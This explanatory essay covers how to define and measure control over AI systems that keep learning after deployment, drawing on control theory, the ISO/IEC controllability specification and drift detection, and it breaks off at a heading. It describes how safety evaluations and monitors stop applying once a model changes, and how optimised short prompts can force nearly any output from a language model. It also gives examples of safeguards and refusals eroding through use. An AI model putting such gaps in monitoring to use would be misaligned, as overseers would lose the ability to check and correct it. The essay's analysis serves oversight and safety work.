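# What "controllable" can mean for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

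## How deployed AI systems change, and what a definition of control must specify

Most AI products stay fixed from release until the developer replaces the model some months later. Others change between releases. They may store notes about a user and consult them the following week, or retrain overnight on the day's data, and a few experimental systems revise how they learn. Continual learning is the usual name for learning from new experience after deployment without retraining from scratch.

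Whether people can control an AI system that keeps learning depends partly on the technology and partly on what "control" means. An engineer who calls a system controllable may mean that an operator can steer it, while a regulator may mean that nobody alters it without permission. Either claim can be checked once if the system never changes, but if the system keeps learning, the claim must also cover versions that do not exist yet when the check is made.

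### Weights, training and memory

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by calculating with a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training sets those numbers. The training program runs the model on an example, scores the output with a formula called the loss (lower is better), works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them slightly. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size, one step is

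$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\nabla L$, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. A large language model has billions of weights, and a single step can shift nearly all of them. Facts, skills and the habit of refusing dangerous requests all sit in the same numbers.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A variant called LoRA, which needs less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares these add-ons to sticky notes in a book. They work for small amendments, but it would take an absurd number of them to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Full fine-tuning also has trouble with new knowledge. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation,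 describes learning from small, specialised collections of text as highly data-inefficient. This inefficiency is one reason why models do not simply pick up a workplace's habits by training on its documents.

In online learning, data arrive as a stream and the model's weights are updated after each example or small batch, with no fixed end to training. Test-time training adjusts the weights while the model is handling a particular input, using that input as training data. Some versions discard the adjustment after the answer, while others keep it, so that it affects later answers. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, uses "test-time training" more loosely, as another name for continual learning in general.

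Language models can also adapt without changes to their weights. Everything in the current session sits in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, so earlier turns influence later answers until the session ends. With persistent memory, the software around the model saves text or data and puts it back into the context window in later sessions, so the model appears to remember.

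### Where a change sits

An update is any lasting change to a system's weights, memory, tools or instructions that affects its later behaviour. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that takes AI agents through ladders of related tasks, has a compact notation for updates. Let $\theta_n$ be the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ whatever the surrounding software keeps from one session to the next, and $e_n$ the new experience: what the agent did and what feedback it got. An update rule $U_n$ turns these into the next state:

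$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1})$$

When the model is frozen, the right-hand side becomes $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$, and all the learning is in the stored memory and tools. So a change can be in the weights, in this stored material, or in $U$ itself.

Where a system stores what it learns determines what anyone can inspect and remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that learning has written into the weights. A newer paper, *In-Cell Learning* (2026), offers a partial exception. Developers often ship weights rounded to four bits, so each stored code stands for a small interval of values. The method writes new knowledge only inside those intervals and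 keeps the update as a separate file, which an operator can subtract to withdraw it. In tests on published models, it stored 83–99% of a set of real facts. Rounding the altered weights again gave back exactly the codes the developer had released, but this also means that a check comparing only the rounded weights would find no change in a model that had learned a great deal.

Memory and tools are easier to read, but someone can read an entry without knowing its effect. For example, a stored note that a user likes short answers may lead the model to leave out a warning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that memory settings, instructions and access to information can change what a fixed model does from session to session. It recommends testing the configuration that people actually use, with variations such as repeated requests, pauses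 between sessions and a different order of disclosures.

A change to the update rule is the easiest to overlook, because on the day it happens the weights and the memory may both stay as they were. Suppose an operator starts counting a user's silence as approval. Nothing about the system's behaviour differs that afternoon, but every later update will. (Where the system itself revises and reuses its update rule, the process is recursive self-improvement.)

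Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort continual learning into three levels, with the frozen system as a baseline:

| Level | What carries the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No adaptation |
| CL1, in-context | The context window | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | An external store of notes, documents or skills | Across sessions |
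| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or the architecture of the agent | Across sessions |

A system can combine several levels. Changes at the first level don't count as updates, because their effects end with the session, but they can still do harm. The researchers point to existing language models whose safeguards weaken over the course of a conversation. They leave out one-off fine-tuning by users and new releases by developers, because neither is continuous and autonomous. Their scheme has no separate level for the update rule, so anyone who uses the levels to decide what to monitor has to add one. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts the field by when the change happens and what drives it, as well as by where it happens. Timing matters directly for control because it determines whether someone could test an update before it takes effect.

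### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual life cycle of a language model as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. The safety case depends on the freeze, because it means users get the same model, M, that evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning during use, the evaluators' report still describes M, but users are using changed versions, M′, M″ and so on.

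Pacchiardi and colleagues state the assumption formally. Let $z$ be the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$. In a frozen system, $z$ always equals its value at release, $z_0$, so a test result applies to every user and every later date. Once $z$ changes, the result is direct evidence about $z_0$ but only indirect evidence about later states. Copies that learn separately also diverge, and Wilf-Townsend observes that there may eventually be at least as many models as users.

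A test of $z_0$ may remain a good guide for months if the updates are small and touch nothing important, but training can have side effects that nobody intended. In one case that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, a developer rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style and ended up with a model that mentioned goblins unusually often. In another, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produced bad behaviour much more widely. Both cases involved deliberate training by developers or researchers, so they show that changes to weights can have unintended effects, but not how often ordinary use would cause them. For ordinary use, there are so far mostly hypothetical scenarios. In one, a medical system learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patients' privacy. In another, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant learns from users' satisfaction.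 People who push back on a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, and after thousands of such exchanges the assistant refuses less, with no attacker involved.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing after every update ideal but infeasible for a general-purpose system that adapts often and differently for each user. Filters and monitors that run during deployment only partly make up for the missing tests, because developers usually calibrate them on the released version. A monitor may then raise alarms about inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist at release. According to the abstract of the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), many alignment techniques, like evaluations, also assume a single static base model. One proposal for managing change is to set drift bounds, which trigger a new evaluation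 once a model has moved a set distance from its tested version.

### Which systems learned from live use

In late 2026, deployed AI models were still normally frozen after training. The large chat models did not change their weights during conversations, and what looked like memory in these products was stored text. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights during use, contrary to a common impression. On 27 November, Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still described language models as normally trained and then frozen. Downes was writing about a new paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights, which they tested by damaging the model and having it repair the fault. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims about common practice, because companies disclose little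 about how often they replace a model with a new version.

The clearest exceptions among language-model products are in programming. According to Wilf-Townsend, the company Cursor was updating Tab, its code-completion model, several times a day by December 2025, but no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Cursor's Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining a larger coding model on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Such frequent releases blur the line between a new version and continual learning. Each release still has a checkpoint, a saved version that someone can test, but the time available for testing has shrunk from weeks to hours. Outside language models, the systems that choose which posts or videos a person sees, called recommender systems, have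 retrained on clicks for years.

Learning in memory and instructions has spread faster. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes teams that save useful memories, revise instructions, test the revisions and have a person approve them, often without thinking of this as continual learning. It guesses that routine weight updates will first become common where volume is high and feedback is clear, conditions that fit the coding tools well.

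### Operational definitions

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, length measured by laying a rod end to end and length measured by timing light are strictly different concepts, because the operations differ. The standard objection is that a measure is not the thing measured. When people build better thermometers, they conclude that the old ones were inaccurate, which would make no sense if temperature were simply whatever the old thermometers showed. Scientists have largely dropped Bridgman's claim about meaning, but they still define concepts by specifying how to measure them, which makes vague claims testable.

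The same gap appears in research on continual learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a higher score after an experience does not establish that an agent has learned, because a single gain does not show that the improvement survives delay and interference, that the agent can revise it when the world changes, or that it carries over to other tasks. The paper adds a measurement for each of these missing parts. Control also needs a measurement for each of its parts, and a concrete case makes it easier to see what they are.

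In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' written messages about appointments, prescriptions and symptoms. Staff read some of the answers and correct the ones they dislike. Every night the vendor's software fine-tunes the assistant's weights on that day's corrections, so the assistant is slightly different each morning. This is parameter-based learning because the retraining runs automatically, without anyone commissioning a new version.

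Suppose the clinic says that it controls how the assistant handles emergencies. For the claim to be testable, it has to name six things:

- the quantity controlled: the share of messages describing urgent symptoms that the assistant fails to pass to a nurse;
- how the clinic measures it: each new version answers the same 200 test messages, which nurses wrote and which stay out of the training data;
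- the tolerance: no misses;
- the period: every morning for a year;
- who may act: the duty nurse, without asking the vendor;
- how fast: the previous version is back within 15 minutes, before the clinic opens.

A definition of control must specify a period, because otherwise one good result on the day of purchase would satisfy it. It must also specify how quickly someone has to respond to problems, or a contract under which the vendor looks into complaints once a quarter would be enough.

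Even the full version is only a measurement, and its result can mislead. If the assistant missed 1.5% of urgent messages, it would get through 200 urgent test messages without a miss about one time in twenty, since $0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$. In a clinic that receives 40 urgent messages a week, it would miss one roughly every twelve days. The calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, but a patient may describe chest pain as "that tight feeling again", which the test may not cover.

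### Four readings of "the clinic controls it"

Emergencies are only one thing the clinic might care about, and a limit on errors is only one way to understand control. Someone who says that the clinic controls its assistant could mean any of these:

- staff can steer it, in that a correction made today shows in tomorrow's answers;
- its behaviour stays within the limits that the clinic tested;
- no update takes effect until a named person at the clinic approves it;
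- the clinic can stop it, or restore an earlier version, whenever it wants.

An AI system can respond to steering as intended and still break its limits. Suppose the receptionists prefer brief replies and shorten a few each day. The assistant learns to be brief, and by spring it has stopped telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. Requiring approval for each update might not have prevented this. A manager who read ten sample answers every morning before signing off could have rejected any update, but no single night's change was large enough to notice.

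Conversely, the vendor might hold the assistant so close to its tested version that most corrections have no effect. Its behaviour then stays within the limits, but the staff cannot get it to give the new opening hours. The power to restore an earlier version is also of little use without a way of knowing when to use it. If the vendor keeps two weeks of checkpoints and the clinic discovers the missing ambulance advice after six weeks, the vendor can still restore an earlier version, but every saved version has the same fault.

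"The clinic" is also ambiguous, because it covers several people and a supplier. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning from use moves some control over a model from its developer, who understands it best, to users who mostly do not understand it. The receptionists in the example change the weights every day without seeing the emergency test. The duty nurse sees the test and can switch versions, but has no say in which corrections go into the training data. The vendor could rewrite the update rule at any time, and under any of the four readings the clinic might not find out.

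## Observing a system and steering it: control theory and the ISO standard

The clinic's staff can steer their assistant if a correction made today shows up in tomorrow's answers. Engineers have had an exact theory of steering since about 1960, when Rudolf Kalman defined what it means for a system to be controllable and observable. His definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of those words. A system can satisfy them and still be very hard to manage.

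### Kalman's definitions

The definitions concern a system's state, which Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes as the least information about the past that is enough to predict its effect on the future. For an aircraft, the state might consist of position, speed and orientation. In the simplest case the state is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers. At each step an operator chooses an input $u$ and sees an output $y$:

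$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t)$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system's state changes without input, $B$ how the input affects that change, and $C$ which parts of the state the instruments measure.

In Kalman's original definition, which Gilbert (1963) quotes, a system is controllable if inputs can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time. In later lectures, Kalman used "reachable" for states the operator can get to from rest and "controllable" for states from which the operator can get back to rest. For the equation above, the reachable and controllable states are the same whenever $A$ is invertible.

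Checking either property takes only a short calculation. Starting from zero, two inputs bring the system to $ABu(0) + Bu(1)$, and $n$ inputs bring it to some combination of the columns of $B, AB, \ldots, A^{n-1}B$. Further steps add no new directions. So the operator can reach every state exactly when

$$\text{rank}\,[B,\ AB,\ \ldots,\ A^{n-1}B] = n$$

The test for observability is the same with $C, CA, \ldots, CA^{n-1}$ stacked on top of each other.

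Take a system with two state variables, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad [B,\ AB] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 1 and the test requires 2, so the system is not controllable. The operator can put $x_1$ anywhere in one step, but $x_2$ grows by 2% per step whatever the operator does. After 50 steps, $x_2$ is $1.02^{50} \approx 2.7$ times its initial size.

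If the instruments measure only $x_1$, the system is not observable either, and the measurements do not reveal the growth. An engineer who tested the system by applying inputs and watching outputs would report excellent control. Kalman (1963) proved that such experiments can determine only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable.

In the clinic, $x_1$ might be the length of the assistant's replies, which staff correct every day, and $x_2$ the rate of missed emergencies, about which no correction ever enters the training data. A rate of 1% would become 2.7% in 50 nights. (A real model is not linear, and training it to be brief could itself raise the rate of missed emergencies, so the example is simpler than the clinic's problem.)

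Failing the test is not always a reason to worry. If the growth factor were 0.98, $x_2$ would shrink on its own to about 36% of its starting value in 50 steps, and most engineers would accept the system.

### What "reachable" leaves out

A system can also pass the test and still be impractical to control. Suppose the input has a tiny effect on the second variable, so that $B = (1, 0.001)$. The rank is now 2, so the system is controllable. But to get from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in two steps, the operator has to apply an input of about 8,333 and then one of −7,500. The first input raises $x_1$ to about 8,333, which no operator would allow if $x_1$ were a temperature or a dose.

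Timing also matters because real inputs have limits. If the operator's input can't exceed 1 in either direction, it can reduce $x_2$ by at most 0.001 per step. Once $x_2$ is above 0.05, its 2% growth adds more than that each step, and no permitted input can bring it back. An operator who notices the problem when $x_2$ is 0.03 has about 25 steps to start acting.

Reaching a state also does not mean that the system will stay there. At $(0, 1)$, an input of zero lets $x_2$ grow to 1.02. Cancelling that growth requires an input of −20, which sends $x_1$ to −20.

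Engineers therefore often replace the yes-or-no rank test with a Gramian, a matrix that measures how easily inputs move each part of the state. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses Gramians to decide which parts of a model's internal state developers can drop during training. For a claim about control, a Gramian is more informative than the rank because it measures the effort required, though the engineer still has to account for limits on the inputs.

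### Controllers that retune themselves

These calculations treat $A$ and $B$ as fixed. In an aircraft they change during the flight, because the same movement of a control surface has a much stronger effect in dense air than in thin air. With a fixed gain (how strongly it reacts to an error), the autopilot would correct too weakly in thin air and too strongly in dense air. An adaptive controller moves the control surfaces in a fast loop, while a slower loop measures how the aircraft responds and adjusts the gain. The slower loop is an update rule, so engineers have decades of experience with one kind of system that keeps learning.

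*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) recounts how researchers first hoped adaptive control would outperform fixed controllers, then turned to designs with stability proofs after hard lessons about trading stability for performance. The classical proofs guarantee that all signals stay bounded and that the error shrinks to zero, even when the machine's parameters are unknown. But they assume a good deal about its structure: an upper limit on the number of state variables, how directly and in which direction the input acts on the output, and the absence of unstable internal behaviour hidden by a steady output.

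In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT simulated what happens when the limit on the number of state variables is slightly wrong. They ran an adaptive controller designed for a machine with one state variable on a machine with three. The effects of the two extra variables died away about fifteen times faster than those of the main one, fast enough that engineers would normally ignore them. But when the command signal contained a fast oscillation, at a frequency where the delay added by the extra variables reversed the machine's response, the update rule pushed the gains the wrong way until the system became unstable. A small persistent disturbance could also make the system unstable, but more slowly. The gain crept up while the output still looked good, and then the system began to oscillate more and more widely.

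Engineers responded with safeguards such as fixed limits on the gains and rules that stop adaptation when the error is too small to be informative. The counterexample still matters for AI systems that learn, because no one can describe the structure of a language model's users and data well enough to check assumptions like these.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. On two of the three aircraft, pilots selected the gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive system that automatically kept the gains close to the highest values at which the aircraft remained stable. It generally worked well. Pilots usually did not notice when one of its electronic components failed, partly because the adaptive gains compensated.

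On 15 November 1967 the third aircraft crashed, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The plane began to drift off its heading during the climb. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the control room had no display of heading. In Kalman's terms, the most important part of the state was therefore unobservable from the ground. Controllers told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he radioed that he was in a spin.

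The plane came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, but according to NASA, it was high enough that Adams had a good chance of recovering and landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The oscillation also kept the system from reducing its pitch response as the air grew denser. Within another 17 seconds the plane was breaking up.

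So the adaptive system destroyed the aircraft, although it did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillation, and note that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. They blame the untested equipment for starting the accident and think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. The original accident board put more weight on Adams's distraction, misreading of his instruments and possible vertigo.

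Adams could have disengaged the MH-96, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that doing so when he switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. The evidence suggests that he forgot while under an extremely high workload. This is a single case, though. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

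### The ISO/IEC definition

A clinic that buys an AI assistant needs a definition of controllability that it can check from outside, because it cannot write down $A$ and $B$. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) offer one in technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller, either an authorised human or another external agent, intervene in the system's functioning. This follows the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, an earlier standard on AI terminology, under which an AI system does not control itself.

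A system can achieve controllability if it meets two conditions:

- it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it;
- it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to change state.

Both conditions resemble Kalman's observability and controllability but are weaker. The controller doesn't have to be able to work out the system's whole state or move the system to every possible state. Under the specification, designers should identify a finite set of target states that stakeholders accept, and test that the system reaches them. The specification also covers the drawbacks of control, such as the time and energy it takes and its side effects, which the rank test doesn't measure.

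A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain. The worst is the out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible instructions. ISO/IEC gives lost communication and limited resources as possible causes.

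In this scheme, a system can fail to operate as specified without entering an unsafe state, as when a credit-scoring system wrongly blocks a loan. A system can also be unsafe while working exactly as specified. According to the ISO specification, developers may be unable to list every state of a deep-learning system in advance. The document describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which some laws require.

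### The clinic assistant before and after an update

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives every message an urgency score from 0 to 1, and the duty nurse sees the scores on a screen. The nurse can type standing instructions, such as "be cautious with chest pain", and can press a button that sends all messages to the staff instead. When the clinic tests the assistant on the day of purchase, messages scoring above 0.7 are urgent, the instruction makes the assistant tell patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the button works. The assistant therefore meets both conditions.

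After two months of nightly fine-tuning, the screen still shows scores and the assistant still accepts instructions. But the corrections have shifted the scale, so a message that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.6, and the nurse never looks at it. The instruction to be cautious still changes the replies, but now by adding a sentence that recommends the patient see a doctor "if worried". Anyone who checks only that the system displays its state and executes instructions will find nothing wrong.

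In Kalman's notation, the clinic tested $(A_0, B_0, C_0)$ and is now operating $(A_{60}, B_{60}, C_{60})$. The change in $C$ alters what a reading means, and the change in $B$ alters what an instruction does. The assistant isn't in an out-of-control state, because it accepts and follows instructions. Checking the current version against the specification would reveal the problem, since control is effective only if it works as intended and has acceptable side effects. A separate clause adds requirements for continuous-learning systems. But the clinic has checked only the version it bought.

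ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control. The button belongs to the control system, and if it sits in the messaging software and the nightly job changes only the weights, it will divert messages in a year exactly as it does today. Observation works the same way, since a count of the messages that reach a nurse, taken from the messaging software, keeps its meaning even if the meaning of the assistant's own urgency score changes. The clinic loses precision by relying on the button, because the button can stop the assistant but cannot make it more careful.

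The clinic could keep the finer controls too if it extended its morning test. It could run the nurses' 200 test messages to check whether urgent cases still score above 0.7, and compare replies with and without each standing instruction to check whether the instruction still works.

### Measuring the controllability of generative models

Researchers have begun to use Kalman's concepts to measure how much an instruction can achieve. An early attempt, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), treats the text in front of a language model as the state and the prompt as the input. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it.

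The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and used an optimisation program to search for prompts of at most ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. Across three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, they found such a prompt at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage. When it was one of the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

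This result is good by Kalman's standard but bad for a clinic that wants its assistant to stay within limits, because the reachable outputs include those that nobody should get, and patients' messages are also inputs. A definition of control based on reachability therefore has to specify whose inputs count, as ISO/IEC does by requiring an authorised controller.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask something closer to what a user wants to know: can a person get a requested quality, such as a given level of formality, from any starting point in a conversation? Their method divides the possible results into $N$ bins, runs many conversations with randomly sampled requests, and records which bins the model reaches. To be sure with confidence $1-\delta$ of finding every bin that comes up with probability at least $p$, the number of samples $m$ from one starting point must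 satisfy

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bins, and both $\delta$ and $p$ at 5%, this gives 104 conversations. The researchers repeat the procedure from many starting points and keep the bins reachable from all of them. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

In one experiment, three small language models were asked for stories at a formality between 0 and 1 and told after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B was not. When told that a story was too formal, the models often overshot instead of settling on the target. But Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and text of a requested length.

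A model that can reach every level may still not produce the level requested. In tests of Qwen models without examples, the share of levels within reach rose with model size, up to 14 billion parameters. But even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Image generators also missed their targets. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one had a median error of about 3.5, and control over where an object appeared was worse. The leading systems of late 2026 are far larger than these language models and may well do better, but the results show that a model can be controllable in one respect and not in another.

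The states a system can reach also depend on where the input enters. In activation steering, an engineer changes a model's internal values while it is running. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, this almost always produces internal states that no prompt could produce. A vendor with access to the internals can therefore control the model in different ways from a nurse typing prompts, and an experiment with one kind of access does not establish what is possible with the other.

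There has been less work on observability. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) examined whether someone who sees only a model's output can tell what hidden state produced it. In one set-up, 35% of hidden state sequences in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B led to identical text. Some newer architectures make the question easier to study. Mamba, a family of language models, contains state equations much like Kalman's, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes versions with matrices designed to pass the rank tests. This makes the model's running summary of a text easier to manipulate and read, but the tests don't measure whether the model's answers are safe.

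Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, bring learning into the same framework. They describe a generative model as a set of nested loops, the slowest of which changes the weights. In their view, weight updates alone cannot guarantee behaviour that depends on the user and the situation, because no training run can cover every situation. They conclude that a controller must also monitor and correct the model while it runs. They define controllable AI informally as AI that reliably behaves acceptably and avoids undesirable behaviour. This definition requires a system to stay within limits, and a system could meet either this requirement or Kalman's test without meeting the other.

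Bhargava et al. and Cheng et al. both measured models with fixed weights, but a vendor could repeat the GenCtrl estimate on each new version of the clinic's assistant. For qualities that would need too many bins, Cheng et al. suggest sorting outputs into safe and unsafe. With two bins, the formula requires 368 sampled inputs from a given starting point, which the vendor could run overnight, to detect with 95% confidence any kind of reply that occurs at least 1% of the time.

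If the sample produces no unsafe replies, the clinic has learned that such replies are rare for inputs like those sampled, but they may still be reachable. Bhargava and colleagues found their most striking prompts by optimisation, and random sampling would almost never find them. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen inputs, starting points and scoring method, so if patients begin to write differently, the clinic needs a new sample even if the weights stay the same.

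## Detecting change: drift monitoring in deployed machine learning

The clinic needs a new sample when patients begin to write differently, but someone has to notice the change first. Companies have long monitored their machine-learning models for drift, usually when the model is fixed and the world around it changes. Their practice suggests that control can also be defined as people's ability to detect important changes in a learning system in time to act.

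### What can drift

Let $x$ be an input, such as a patient's message, and $y$ the correct answer, or label, such as "urgent". Three kinds of drift concern the probabilities with which these occur:

- Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Older patients join the service and write longer messages, but any given message is as urgent as before.
- Label shift is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In flu season more messages are urgent, but urgent messages read as they always did.
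- Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. After a safety warning about a drug, a message about a mild rash is urgent when last week it was routine.

Real changes often combine several kinds of drift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, which makes a disease more common while mutations and vaccines alter its symptoms. Faults can also look like drift. If the messaging software starts cutting off long messages, $P(x)$ changes, but the assistant should not adapt to the change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) treats such data corruption separately for this reason.

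All of these changes happen outside the model. The clinic's assistant changes as well, and its error rate reflects both. Write $R_t(f)$ for the error rate of version $f$ on the messages of day $t$, with $f_0$ the tested version and $f_t$ today's. Then

$$R_t(f_t) - R_0(f_0) = \big[R_t(f_0) - R_0(f_0)\big] + \big[R_t(f_t) - R_t(f_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change that would have happened even if the assistant had stayed the same, and the second is what learning added or removed. To measure them separately, the vendor has to keep running the tested version on current messages. The nurses' fixed test messages are an easier way to check the assistant alone, since neither the messages nor the right answers change.

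### How the detectors work

A two-sample test compares recent data with a reference sample and calculates how likely a difference this large would be if nothing had changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers usually test the inputs for changes in $P(x)$ and test the prediction errors for concept drift.

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a shift. An engineer sorts the data into bins, with shares $p_i$ in the reference period and $q_i$ now, and computes

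$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose 50% of the clinic's messages used to concern appointments, 30% prescriptions and 20% symptoms, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The terms of the population stability index are $-0.1 \times \ln 0.8 \approx 0.022$, zero, and $0.1 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.041$, which add up to about 0.06. By custom, anything under 0.1 counts as stable, even though the share of messages about symptoms, the ones most likely to be urgent, has grown by half.

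The PSI also does not account for sample size. With 1,000 messages in each period, a chi-squared test shows that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. With 50 in each, it would arise by chance about 46% of the time. Neither calculation shows whether the assistant handles the extra messages well. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) concludes that teams should choose and calibrate drift measures for each deployment, because no single measure suits every deployment.

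Other detectors watch the model's errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) remembers the lowest error rate so far and raises an alarm when the current rate is well above it, by convention about three standard deviations. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when the two parts differ by more than chance would explain. CUSUM, or cumulative sum, adds up small excesses until they become conspicuous:

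$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary errors, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

### False alarms and delay

Suppose the assistant normally misses 2% of urgent messages, an update raises this to 8%, and the clinic sets $k$ at 0.04. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change after about 50 urgent messages on average, or just over a week at 40 a week. The clinic also gets a false alarm roughly every four months. With a threshold of 4, false alarms come about once in five years, but detection takes about 100 messages, or two and a half weeks. That is too late to roll back the update if the vendor keeps only two weeks of checkpoints.

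Frequent false alarms also cause harm, because staff stop responding to alarms or the system reacts to them automatically. In experiments where every alarm reset the model, *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found that a large number of false alarms made predictions worse in nearly all cases.

Many monitors have a higher false-alarm rate than their owners think. It is common to rerun a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new observation, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that one such monitor raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A carefully calibrated version of Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms within its limit but caught one real change only 8% of the time.

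Calibration can also fail when real data are messier than the data used to set the threshold. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds on shuffled data to give a 5% false-alarm rate. The same thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 68–99% on two real streams in their original order, which were drifting in ways the experiment was not meant to detect. Thresholds calibrated on the ordered data removed the false alarms, but the detectors then almost never found the corruption they were meant to catch.

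Published scores for detectors depend on how late an alarm can come and still count as correct. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set window after the drift begins, and counts later alarms as false. For the clinic, the sensible window is the time in which it can still respond to the drift.

### Late and missing labels

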